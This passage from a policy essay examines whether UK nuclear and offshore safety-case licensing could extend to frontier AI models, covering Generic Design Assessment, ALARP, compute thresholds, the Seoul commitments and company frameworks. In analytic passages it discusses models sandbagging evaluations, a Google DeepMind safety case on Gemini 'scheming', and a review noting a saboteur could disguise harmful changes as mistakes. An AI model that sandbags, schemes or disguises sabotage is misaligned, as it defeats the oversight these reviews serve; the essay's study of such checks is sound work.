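The lack of an AI disaster probably helps explain why ministers felt able to delay. After the Piper Alpha disaster, ministers had to answer to Cullen's inquiry. Nobody had comparable power over ministers in 2026, and they could easily treat a near miss at an American company as someone else's problem.

Britain had suffered no AI disaster when Labour made its 2024 promise, so the lack of one does not explain why the promise lapsed. Nor were ministers in late 2026 waiting for proof of danger. Burnham told MPs that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", yet days later his business secretary rejected compulsory independent testing. The government responded to the near misses by pursuing cyber defence and international agreement.

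A real disaster might not have changed that choice. A cyberattack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for the health service, delayed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death, according to UK Parliament's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026). The government cited the death as a reason to improve cyber security across the public sector. If an AI-enabled attack killed someone, ministers could respond the same way, by imposing stricter duties on hospitals and their suppliers but none on the model's developer.

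## The licensed installation and the AI model

Even after a fatal AI accident, ministers who wanted a safety case law would have to decide what the regulator was permitting. A reactor stands on a site and an oil platform stands in the sea, but a frontier model is a file of numbers, called weights, that runs on any sufficiently powerful set of computers. According to the installation explanation, the older schemes do not fit such a thing. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

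1. British permission attaches to a bounded physical installation.
2. One operator controls the installation.
3. The operator can list the installation's hazards and describe its use.
4. A frontier model has no boundary, no single operator and no fixed use.
5. Britain therefore cannot carry the scheme over to AI.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises alone. If they are true, ministers cannot simply add AI models to an existing list of installations, but Parliament could still require permission for something other than an installation. HSE licenses firms for asbestos work even though they move from building to building, and self-driving vehicles will need authorisation although they have no site. The premises matter because a law copied from the nuclear or offshore scheme would need a substitute for every feature of an installation that AI lacks.

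### Sites, structures and moving rigs

Under the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, nobody may "use a site" for a reactor unless ONR has granted a licence "in respect of the site". The site should normally be one continuous area, and the applicant must supply a map of its boundary. ONR wants the boundary to be unmistakable because the licence conditions depend on it and it helps to determine the extent of the company's liability for radiation damage.

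The site boundary is less rigid than it looks on the map. If the operator relies on flood defences outside the site, its safety case has to cover them too. ONR also expects to license a future underground waste store whose tunnels may lie well away from its surface buildings, and to define that site with three-dimensional coordinates.

The legal definition of an offshore installation, reproduced in HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations and Pipelines Works* (2002), covers a "structure" used for purposes such as drilling "while standing or stationed in relevant waters". Ministers had just widened it to include separate units that supply an installation with energy, information or substances. Lawmakers can evidently redefine an installation as the technology changes, but so far the definition has always covered a physical object.

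A licence could draw a different kind of exact boundary by naming a model's hash, a short code computed from the model file that in practice identifies only that file. But anyone who retrains the model slightly produces a file with a new hash and perhaps the same dangers. A workable law would have to specify how much change makes a new model.

Mobile drilling rigs weaken the first premise further. A rig's accepted safety case applies to the rig rather than to a single location, so movement does not prevent permission. Copying is a greater obstacle, because a thousand copies of a model can run at once.

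### Control and use

The second premise is broadly true of the older laws. HSE explains that some offshore duties require a single duty holder in control of the installation. The "owner" of a rig is the person who controls its operation, even if a bank or another company owns it financially.

Other companies still have duties. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, an oil company that appoints someone else to run a platform must ensure that the operator is capable. When a rig works alongside a platform, both duty holders must ensure that the regulator is notified of the joint operation. An AI law could similarly make the developer responsible for the model, and make a business that builds a product on the model responsible for the tools and data the business adds.

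The third premise is harder to dismiss. An offshore safety case must show that the duty holder has identified "all hazards with the potential to cause a major accident", as far as could reasonably be expected at the time. For a mobile rig, the owner must also cover "all operations the installation is capable of performing", not just the next job. This rule suits a general-purpose model well, because a developer can try to find out what the model is able to do even though nobody can predict everything that millions of users will request.

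Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case along these lines for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. Experts choose which dangerous capabilities to consider, and the developer presents test results showing that the model lacks them. But developers discover many of a model's abilities only by testing it after training, whereas engineers know what a rig can do because they designed it.

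Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases that rest mainly on a developer's failure to find problems before release. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it did not crash in tests. They propose beginning the safety case before training and updating it until the model is retired. That would give a regulator more to judge, though it would not make the list of hazards complete.

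### Approving a reactor design before choosing a site

The nearest British precedent for assessing a model is Generic Design Assessment (GDA), in which ONR and the environmental regulators examine a reactor design separately from any application to build it at a particular site. They developed the process after a government energy review in 2006, and the first assessments began in 2007. The reactor's designer usually requests the assessment, and may never operate the reactor in Britain.

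ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) divides the work into three steps:

- **Initiation, about 12 months:** ONR and the designer agree the scope and timetable, and the designer identifies gaps in its safety case.
- **Fundamental assessment, about 12 months:** ONR looks for faults that could rule out the design altogether.
- **Detailed assessment, about 24 months:** ONR examines samples of the safety and security arguments in depth.

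A full assessment typically covers 22 technical topics, from fuel to human factors. Without a real site to study, ONR judges the design against a "generic site envelope", a set of assumed site conditions within which the reactor must be safe. ONR also expects the designer to address ALARP at this stage, so the test can apply to a design as well as a working plant.

If the design passes, ONR issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation valid for ten years. Questions that depend on the operator or the site become "assessment findings", which the future operator must resolve. ONR does not reassess what it has accepted unless the design changes or new information casts doubt on it.

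The confirmation does not allow anyone to build or run a reactor. It has no binding legal status and does not guarantee a site licence. A company with both a confirmation and a licence still has to pass ONR's hold points. Four designs had completed the process by 2022, but only one, the EPR, has reached construction in Britain.

GDA is voluntary, but if a company skips it, ONR assesses the reactor design as part of the site licence application. ONR refuses applications that include no plan for an early design review. The compulsory licence therefore gives designers a reason to volunteer. A voluntary assessment of AI models would lack that incentive unless developers also needed permission at a later stage.

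The process can also handle a foreign design intended for many sites. In September 2026 the government directed regulators to begin assessing the Xe-100, a small reactor from the American company X-energy. *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that X-energy and the British company Centrica plan a fleet of them, starting at Hartlepool. X-energy expects the British regulators to use documents and safety analysis that the American regulator has reviewed.

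An AI developer is like the reactor designer, because it makes one design that other organisations use. The equivalent of the site envelope would be limits on use, such as no control of laboratory equipment and no unsupervised access to the internet. A hospital that wanted to go beyond those limits would have to make its own argument for doing so.

The comparison fails in three ways. First, the assessment process is far too slow. According to ONR, the assessment of one Chinese-backed design, the UK HPR1000, lasted from January 2017 to February 2022. A frontier model can be out of date within a year. Second, ONR declines to assess a safety system separately from its plant because it is not in a position to approve parts "which may be used in a range of applications", and a general-purpose model is meant to be used that way. Third, every site where a company builds an accepted design needs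 a licence, but nobody could license every place where a copy of a model runs.

### From training to open weights

The licensing scheme's fit depends on who holds a model's weights and what they are doing with them. Both can change, but the fourth premise treats a model as the same kind of thing throughout its life.

| Stage | Duty holder | Nearest thing to an installation | Could the regulator withdraw permission? |
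|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | The data centres running the training | Yes, by ordering the developer to stop |
| Internal use | The developer | The servers on which its staff and agents run the model | Yes, while the developer holds every copy |
| Release through the developer's servers | The developer, with some duties for business customers | The online service, wherever its servers are | Yes, by ordering the developer to switch it off or block British users |
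| Release of open weights | The developer at the moment of release, then anyone who runs a copy | None, or every computer with a copy | In law, but with little practical effect |

Training most resembles the construction of a reactor. The developer adjusts the model's weights by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Buhl and colleagues note that a safety case could inform the decision to begin a run. The regulator could set hold points before the run starts and before anyone uses the trained model. But the data centres may be in different countries, whereas a nuclear site is normally continuous. After stopping a run, the developer would also still have the last saved copy of the weights, so an order to stop would have to cover that copy.

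A model can be dangerous in internal use, before the public has heard of it. The prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release. The developer is the obvious duty holder, but it is hard to say when operation begins, because staff may start using a model gradually. Offshore law solves a similar problem by using a physical event to mark the start. Under the 2015 regulations, a production platform starts operating when drilling that may release petroleum begins, or when petroleum first comes aboard through a pipeline or well. The equivalent event for AI might be the first time a model can run code or use the internet without a person approving each step.

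When a developer releases a model through its own servers, customers send requests over the internet and never receive the weights. This makes the model easier to control than a nuclear plant in one respect. It does nothing once the developer stops running it, whereas someone must still guard a plant's radioactive material after ONR revokes the licence. An AI regulator might still hesitate to revoke a licence if hospitals and businesses had come to depend on the service.

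Hosted models also change often. The sample safety case from Buhl and colleagues leaves one margin for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and supporting software, and a second margin for some further training. Once improvements exceed these margins, the developer must prepare a new case. This requirement would work much like the offshore rule on material changes, provided the developer measured the improvements honestly.

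The fourth premise holds for the release of open weights. The regulator can forbid further publication, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded, and some of those people will remove the safeguards. The regulator would have to require permission before publication and treat that permission as irreversible.

British law already provides for that kind of decision on genetically modified organisms, which can also multiply until no one can recall them. But the regulator can start by allowing a small field trial, while a model on the internet can spread around the world in a day.

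A defender of the installation explanation could argue that this one gap makes the other controls pointless, because people will download an open-weight model if Britain blocks a hosted one. The objection is strong if the two are equally capable. If open-weight models lag behind the best hosted ones, requiring permission for hosted models would still control the newest dangers for a time, and British institutions could use that time to prepare.

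### Trying to apply ALARP to a model

An offshore operator can compare the cost of a precaution with the deaths it should prevent. Suppose an AI developer tries to do the same for a system that monitors users' requests for signs of weapon-making. The system costs £20 million for the single year in which the model is in service. The calculation again uses a round £2 million as the value of preventing a death:

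Benefit = chance of an accident in the year × deaths per accident × share of the risk removed × £2 million

The developer knows the cost, but the other figures have to be guesses.

| Chance of an accident in the year | Deaths per accident | Share of the risk removed | Expected deaths prevented | Benefit | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1,000 | 50% | 0.00005 | £100 | 200,000 |
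| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% | 1 | £2 million | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 50% | 5 | £10 million | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 million | 50% | 5,000 | £10 billion | 0.002 |

With HSE's rough multiplier of three for risks to workers, the developer could refuse the system in the first two cases and would have to install it in the last two. The multiplier hardly matters, because the benefit varies by a factor of 100 million.

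The missing accident frequency causes much of this variation. Oil companies have decades of records on leaks, fires and failed valves, while frontier AI has a short history and its models keep changing. The first row uses a figure from Buhl and colleagues. Their sample safety case treats a risk as unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or more. They offer this as an example of a target, not an estimate of any model's risk.

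The exposed population is also unclear. A platform endangers only people on or near it, but a pandemic that someone started with a model's help could kill people who had never used AI. HSE's limits for individual risk give strange results when applied to a whole country. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the most that HSE would normally tolerate for a member of the public, would mean about 6,900 deaths a year among Britain's 69 million people. Even the "broadly acceptable" level of 1 in a million would mean 69.

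In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE proposed that a chance above 1 in 5,000 a year of a single accident killing 50 or more people should be intolerable at a major industrial site. A regulator could set a similar limit for AI, but the developer would still have to estimate the chance of such an accident.

The third missing number is the effect of the safeguard. A developer can test how many dangerous requests a filter blocks, but attackers adapt. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and someone makes 100 independent attempts, there is about a 63% chance that at least one gets through. An attacker might also switch to another model, and then the safeguard would protect the developer's reputation more than the public.

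These gaps rule out a credible cost-benefit calculation, but not necessarily a permissioning law. Inspectors settle most ALARP questions by asking whether the company follows recognised good practice, and Parliament licensed reactors decades before HSE published numerical limits for risk. An AI regulator could likewise begin by requiring the precautions that careful developers already take. This would be difficult because good practice for AI is new and the regulated companies would have written most of it.

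### What else Britain could license

The developer could hold a licence that covers every model it trains above a certain level. Much of the nuclear licence already concerns the operator's staff, committees and procedures. Offshore law also has a company-wide element. The regulations ministers made in 2015 originally required the duty holder to write a policy for preventing major accidents at its installations outside the European Union as well as those in British waters.

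The objection is that a well-run company can still release a dangerous model. Licence conditions could address this by requiring permission at particular stages, as ONR's hold points do. The law would also have to decide whether a small firm that modifies someone else's model counts as a developer. Licensing such firms could burden hundreds of them, but exempting them could leave dangerous modifications uncontrolled. Enforcing the law against developers based abroad is a separate problem.

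Licensing data centres would preserve most of the old scheme, because a data centre has an address, an owner and a large electricity supply that is hard to hide. Inspectors could visit it and order the owner to cut off a customer.

The owner of a data centre may rent computers to thousands of customers without knowing what they run. The building's location is also a poor guide to where harm will occur. A developer could train a model in Texas and offer it to users in Leeds without using a British data centre. A licence for British data centres would then control local computing but leave British users exposed to that model.

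The law could require permission for any training run that uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The sample model in Buhl and colleagues takes 10²⁶ operations to train before fine-tuning. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to do that much work. The developer can estimate the total before starting a run, so it would know in advance whether it needed permission. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risks, but it imposes duties on their developers instead of requiring a licence.

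Computing power is only a rough measure of danger, and it becomes less accurate over time. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, then in three years a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with an eighth of the operations. A developer can also improve a model after training by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem. Chemical safety law has a similar weakness, because the heaviest duties depend on how many tonnes of a substance a site holds, however well the site is managed. Ministers could lower the AI threshold by regulation, but each reduction would bring in more companies, including some whose models posed little risk.

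The threshold would work best for deciding which developers need a licence, with the licence conditions then controlling internal use and release. This approach doesn't need a fixed site or a complete list of uses. A regulator would still need to be able to judge whether a developer's argument was good enough at each stage, and licensing could do nothing about weights that were already public.

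## Safety cases for AI as research, without legal force

In 2024, researchers in Britain began working out what a developer's safety case might look like, and at least one developer has since published its own. The safety case passed from British industry to frontier AI, but only as a voluntary method.

### The Institute's programme

In August 2024, a month after the new government promised binding rules, the Institute announced a research programme on safety cases. It took its definition of a safety case from Defence Standard 00-56, which the Ministry of Defence uses to manage the safety of its equipment.

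The programme focused on models more advanced than any then in existence, and particularly on the danger of people losing control of one. The Institute said that nobody could yet write a full safety case for such a model, because the science was unfinished. It planned instead to write "sketches", which set out in detail the argument and evidence that one safety method would need, with guesses where results are missing. Readers can look for flaws in the argument and see which experiments to run next. The Institute started work on sketches with two frontier developers and several outside groups, including the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

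Researchers disagreed about basic matters, such as whether a capable model would try to defeat the measures meant to control it. An offshore operator and an inspector, by contrast, agree that gas burns, even if they disagree about how likely a leak is.

Buhl and colleagues at GovAI compared safety cases with specific rules and concluded that safety cases suit frontier AI, because experts can't yet say which precautions reliably work, developers know more about their models than officials do, and the few companies involved can afford the cost. They also warned that reviewing a safety case requires subjective judgement, that a regulator might come to depend on the companies for expertise, and that the public may struggle to check a long and partly secret document.

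The paper recommended that developers write safety cases for their next generation of models and promise not to release later generations until a safety case had passed internal review. It advised governments to encourage this, fund research and "consider" using safety cases to check compliance with any future law. It did not call for an immediate acceptance regime.

The Institute published a safety case template in December 2024 and four more pieces on safety cases by June 2025, including an example about safeguards against misuse. Developers had no legal obligation to follow any of them.

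### An argument that a model cannot help hackers

Staff from GovAI and the Institute wrote the template together. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out an "inability argument", which holds that a model is safe enough because it could not do the harm even without safeguards. Testers already make this argument implicitly whenever they treat a low score on a test of dangerous abilities as reassuring, as AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* points out. The template makes each step explicit, from the top claim down to the evidence:

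1. **Objective:** releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. **Kinds of attack:** the developer tests the model's ability to help with familiar attacks, and watches for new kinds after release.
3. **Risk models:** each familiar attack has an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical person with no hacking expertise looks for software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer starts with the easiest attacks, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
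4. **Proxy tasks:** the developer uses practice exercises in place of real attacks. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a practice system.
5. **Threshold:** experiments with people, or expert estimates, show what score separates the non-expert from a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level up.
6. **Result:** the model does not score above the threshold in the chosen tests, which may include people using the model as well as the model working alone.
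7. **Elicitation:** the testers got the best performance they could from the model, using tools, better instructions and extra training where the risk justified it. The model also did not "sandbag", meaning deliberately underperform.

Suppose that non-experts solve 10% of the exercises and apprentices solve 40%. Non-experts using the model solve 25%, so the developer concludes that the model doesn't raise them to apprentice level. A month later somebody connects the same model to ordinary hacking tools, and non-experts using the combination solve 55%. The developer reported its result accurately, but the claim that it had drawn out the model's full ability was false. The test therefore no longer supports the claim about non-experts, or the safety case's top-level objective, which depends on that claim.

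For some recent models, the claim about non-experts would fail even if the testing were done correctly. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of nine AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser and wrote working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic could not credibly argue that Mythos is unable to help an amateur find flaws.

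A developer that can't argue its model is incapable of serious harm, known as an inability argument, has to argue that its safeguards will prevent misuse or that the model will reliably behave well. Buhl and colleagues found much less science to support either of these than to support an inability argument. AISI had also warned that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test scores approach the danger threshold, so such an argument is most convincing for models well below the threshold, which least need a safety case.

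### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The text, which the policy archive AGORA (2024) reproduces, commits each company to assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. The company must set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it chose them and say how it will stay within them. It must not develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below those thresholds. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

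The promise not to deploy resembles a permissioning regime in which the company is its own regulator. But safety cases don't appear in the commitments, and a company could publish a framework without arguing that a particular model was safe.

The companies also promised to share details too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments, meaning those of the countries where they had their headquarters. None of the original 16 companies was headquartered in Britain, so Britain got no clear right to see the evidence behind commitments it had helped to negotiate.

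When Computer Weekly asked the technology department whether voluntary promises were enough, it replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). Two years later, the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai, which had signed under its earlier name Zhipu, had not published a framework. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger threshold. The companies could do this without breaking any British law.

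### Which company documents are safety cases

Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to the British model. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it would write a safety case for the safeguards on such a model, and would make the model generally available only if a corporate governance body approved the case. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large internal rollouts of some models.

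This is a form of acceptance, but the company chooses who grants it. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* added a section on governance, which *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls thin. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which internal body could stop a release independently of the executives. It found that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's internal safety advisory group.

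Anthropic moved away from fixed requirements when it substantially rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The person who led the rewrite said in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work.

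The new policy introduced Risk Reports. The first, from Anthropic, assesses the extent of several kinds of catastrophic risk from the company's systems, given their abilities and safeguards. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an external review of a report and must approve the reviewer. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets rules for reviewers' access and the contents of a review.

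A Risk Report has much of the substance of a safety case, but it covers the company's systems together and estimates the size of the risk, whereas a safety case starts from a claim that one system is safe enough for a stated use.

The clearest published example of a company's safety case is a 2025 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, who argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by "scheming", or secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. They reasoned that a scheming model would need to understand its own situation and be as good at acting covertly as the most skilled people, and they presented tests as evidence that Gemini lacked these abilities.

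| Document | Argues that a system is safe enough? | States a use and setting? | Safety case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | No; they are promises about conduct | No | No |
| Company frameworks | No; they are policies for many models | No | No |
| Inability template | Only in outline | The developer must fill this in | No |
| Anthropic's first Risk Report | It assesses the level of risk | It covers several systems together | Partly |
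| Google DeepMind's scheming paper | Yes, for one danger | Internal use, loosely described | Yes, but a narrow one |

### What safety engineers object to

Advocates of safety cases for AI often point to their use in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record is relevant only if AI developers also adopt the practices behind it. Engineers in those industries start by identifying events that could cause harm. They remove the hazards they can, reduce the others, and record who accepted the risk that remains. The safety case then explains and justifies this work. AI researchers, by contrast, have mostly begun with a finished model and a short list of dangerous abilities.

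One of the paper's examples is the template's claim that a model creates no unacceptable risk of new kinds of cyberattack. The template supports this claim with evidence that the developer will monitor for new attacks, revise its safety case and take the model offline in an emergency, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. The gap matters because these plans show only that the developer intends to react. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could occur before the developer can respond, and that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

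There are established ways to do the missing hazard analysis. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies one of them, STPA, which looks for dangerous interactions between a system and the people and machines controlling it. The template mentions STPA as a technique developers could use, but leaves the analysis to them.

The most detailed criticism concerns Google DeepMind's scheming paper. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe a review that took six people about a day a week for three months. The reviewers praised the paper's clear argument and the company's decision to publish its tests. But they found gaps that an offshore inspector would also notice:

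- **Hazards:** the company published no full hazard analysis and did not define "severe harm". The reviewers had to supply their own definition, which included a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses.
- **Operating context:** the paper covers "internal deployment" without saying which teams would use the model or who would oversee them. It might mean a few researchers or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It is also unclear whether the "model" includes tools and long-term memory.
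- **Independent assessment:** the developer wrote the argument and ran the tests. The outside reviewers had little contact with the company, and could not tell whether it had used the safety case to decide on deployment.

They also disputed the paper's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The company had inferred from this premise that a scheming model would need exceptional stealth to do so. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The crash required only privileged access and a failure of ordinary checks.

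The CrowdStrike failure was an accident, so Google DeepMind could answer that a saboteur would still have to hide a harmful change from people looking for one. That only partly answers the objection, because a saboteur could make the change look like an ordinary mistake. The reviewers' other example, the trading firm Knight Capital, is weaker. Faulty software lost the firm more than $460 million in 2012, less than half the financial loss in the reviewers' own definition of severe harm.

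AI researchers had conceded many of these points in advance. Goemans and colleagues called their template a proof of concept and said the central challenge for AI safety cases may be dealing with uncertainty about whether an analysis is complete. The Institute said a full case would also have to cover the company's safety culture and staff training. Buhl and colleagues wanted developers to begin the safety case during development, and explained that many established techniques are hard to apply to a general-purpose system whose workings nobody fully understands. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the outside review began and could comment on a draft. The reviewers thought the gaps reflected the state of the field.

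These concessions answer the charge that AI researchers misunderstood safety cases, but the gaps remain. Google DeepMind's paper would probably fail the offshore test, which requires the duty holder to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident.

The shortage of published safety cases also affects AI companies' customers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, imagined a robot manufacturer that wants an AI agent to write code for machines working beside people. The manufacturer would benefit from the developer's safety case when writing its own, but developers do not make such cases available. They also warned that companies can now use AI to produce documents that look coherent without anyone understanding the risks. The Nimrod review found a similar problem in a safety case written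 by people.

### Whether the method was too immature for a law

The immaturity argument is strongest against a law requiring a regulator to accept each safety case. Buhl and colleagues advised decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods were more robust, and said regulators might wait until they could explain their expectations to developers. Reviewing Google DeepMind's paper took about four person-months for one round of comments on one danger. A regulator that hurried through such reviews could approve weak arguments and give the public false confidence.

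Buhl and colleagues treat the lack of an agreed method separately from the lack of safeguards for very dangerous models. Developers can improve the method by writing more safety cases. Missing safeguards are a reason not to release a model, because without them the developer cannot show that it is safe enough. On this view, scientific ignorance is a reason to hold back the model rather than the law. But a strict law might keep some useful models off the market for years, and ministers who want AI to bring economic growth may not accept that.

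The offshore regulations set a deadline that made operators work out how to apply safety cases to their own platforms. They did not have to invent the method, because chemical sites already submitted similar documents and engineers knew how to study leaks, fires and explosions. A legal deadline can make companies apply and improve a known technique, but it cannot guarantee a scientific discovery. If Parliament had required AI developers in 2024 to have their safety cases accepted by a regulator, they would probably have submitted inability arguments. Those might have been adequate at first, but by 2026 the regulator would have had to reject them for the most capable models or lower its standard.

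Buhl and colleagues suggested a way to start before the method is settled. Parliament could require developers to submit safety cases while giving the regulator no power to penalise them or restrict release. Part of the law's purpose would be to give officials experience in reviewing safety cases, so it would not have to wait for the method to mature. Parliament could add stronger powers later if the evidence justified them.

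The timing also suggests that the method's immaturity was not the main reason the promise lapsed. The government's own Institute publicly described the method's limits in August 2024, only weeks after ministers had promised to legislate. The method improved over the next two years, although the models did too, but ministers still did not introduce even a duty to submit a safety case.

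## How the 2023 white paper chose to regulate uses rather than models

In March 2023, more than a year before the Institute started work on safety cases, the UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* explained why ministers had decided not to regulate AI models themselves. A white paper states government policy and often comes before a bill, but ministers said they did not intend to legislate at first. Britain's existing regulators would instead deal with uses of AI in the sectors they already covered.

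### Five principles and no new regulator

Ministers gave the regulators five principles to apply:

- **Safety, security and robustness:** an AI system should work reliably, and someone should keep assessing its risks.
- **Transparency and explainability:** people should be able to find out when and how an organisation uses AI, in as much detail as the risk justifies.
- **Fairness:** AI should not undermine legal rights or discriminate unfairly.
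- **Accountability and governance:** it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its life.
- **Contestability and redress:** people should be able to challenge a harmful decision.

The principles had no legal force. Regulators were to apply them using their existing powers, and the public gained no new rights. Ministers expected to later introduce a legal duty for regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, but said they would drop the idea if the system worked without it. The duty would have applied to regulators, not AI companies, and a regulator could have met it by considering a principle and deciding that its sector needed no action.

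Under the white paper, a team inside government would handle issues that affected more than one sector. It would keep a register of AI risks, watch for new ones, check whether the principles worked and help regulators give consistent advice. It would also monitor unlikely but extreme dangers, such as AI-assisted biological attacks. The team could warn ministers about a risk that no regulator covered, but it would have no power over developers.

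Ministers rejected a new AI regulator because they thought it would cause confusion and conflict with the existing ones.

### The reasoning behind it

The government's argument had three premises and a conclusion:

1. The risk from an AI system depends on how people use it.
2. Existing regulators understand the uses in their own sectors.
3. An early law would soon be out of date and would discourage innovation and investment.
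4. Britain therefore needs no general AI law for now.

Risk often depends on use. A tool that spots superficial scratches on machinery poses little danger, even in a power station. A chatbot that answers a clothing shop's customers needs less supervision than the same technology in medical diagnosis. Regulators also told the government that not using AI can be risky, since a plant might go without a tool that would have made it safer.

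Existing regulators know their sectors, but the government's own research found that many of them lacked technical expertise in AI. In its reply to the white paper, ONR (2023) described finding suitably qualified people as one of the biggest challenges in developing good practice for AI.

The claim that an early law would soon be out of date is weaker. HSE regulates workplaces under a 1974 Act, and ONR licenses nuclear sites under a 1965 one. Both regulators say their law already covers AI, because it sets goals and leaves the means open. The white paper's approach relied on old statutes like these. A law becomes outdated quickly if it specifies a technique or test, but a duty to write a safety case need not specify either. Ministers could fairly answer that even a goal-setting law must define which models it covers, and that a threshold chosen in 2023 might have needed changing within a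 year or two.

Regulation could either encourage or discourage investment. Ministers worried about burdens on small firms, since most digital technology businesses employ fewer than 50 people. But businesses had told them that uncoordinated rules and gaps in the law were slowing the adoption of AI. ITPro's *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* reported similar demands for clarity and oversight later that year.

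Even if all three premises are true, they count only against a general law. A law limited to the few companies developing frontier models would not have covered the clothing shop or most small firms.

Ministers recognised that regulators could not fill the gap in the law on self-driving vehicles, and Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. Because driving is a use of AI, ministers could require permission for it without regulating models.

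### One model in many places

Suppose an overseas developer releases a general-purpose model that sometimes swaps the day and the month in a date. The model can also supply enough biological knowledge to help someone make a weapon.

| Who uses the model | What could go wrong | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital, to rank patients by urgency | The model misjudges how long someone has been ill | The medical devices regulator, through its rules for the hospital's tool |
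| A recruitment firm, to shortlist applicants | It finds gaps in people's careers that do not exist | The data protection regulator, mainly against the firm |
| A chemical plant, to plan maintenance | It skips an overdue inspection | HSE, against the plant's operator |
| A private person, to make a biological weapon | It gives useful help | The police, but no sector regulator |
| The developer, to run agents before release | The agents break into another company's systems | The police, but no sector regulator |

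Each regulator might have to discover the problem with dates separately, and none has a general power to make the developer correct it for everyone. Regulation by use is harder to apply to the private person and the developer's agents, because no regulated business stands between the model and the victim.

Ministers saw part of this problem in 2023. They wrote that large language models, the kind behind chatbots, were "unlikely to be directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator", and recognised that a defect in such a model could quickly affect every product built on it. But they thought it premature to act, and feared that making developers responsible for too much of what others did with their models would hamper innovation. They did raise the idea of a legal duty to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

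### What HSE and ONR could do inside a plant

In February 2024 ministers asked some regulators to publish their approaches to AI by the end of April. The UK government's *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* lists those that did, including HSE and ONR.

ONR (2024) welcomed the white paper and said it judges AI by the same principles as any other technology. The duty holder must justify any claim that an AI system makes a site safe, and it keeps legal responsibility even if a supplier does some of the work. The more safety relies on the system, the more the duty holder must explain. It need only show that a failure of the AI could not cause harm if conventional equipment can control the risk, but ONR expects a much fuller explanation if the AI performs a critical safety function. No British civil nuclear operator was using AI for such a function at the time.

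HSE takes a similar approach in other workplaces. Employers must assess any use of AI that affects health and safety, and reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE considers three of the five principles relevant to its work, but not fairness or redress. It also regulates AI in the design and supply of workplace machinery, so it can act against the maker of a faulty robot as well as the factory that uses it.

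If a nuclear operator wanted to use a general-purpose model to schedule maintenance on its cooling pumps, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) could withhold its consent under the site licence, or later order the operator to stop using the model. If the developer refused to share evidence about the model, ONR could find the operator's safety case inadequate, and the developer might lose a customer.

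But the licence binds only the operator. ONR could not use it to make the developer disclose its tests, retrain the model or delay a release, and the developer could keep selling the same model to other customers.

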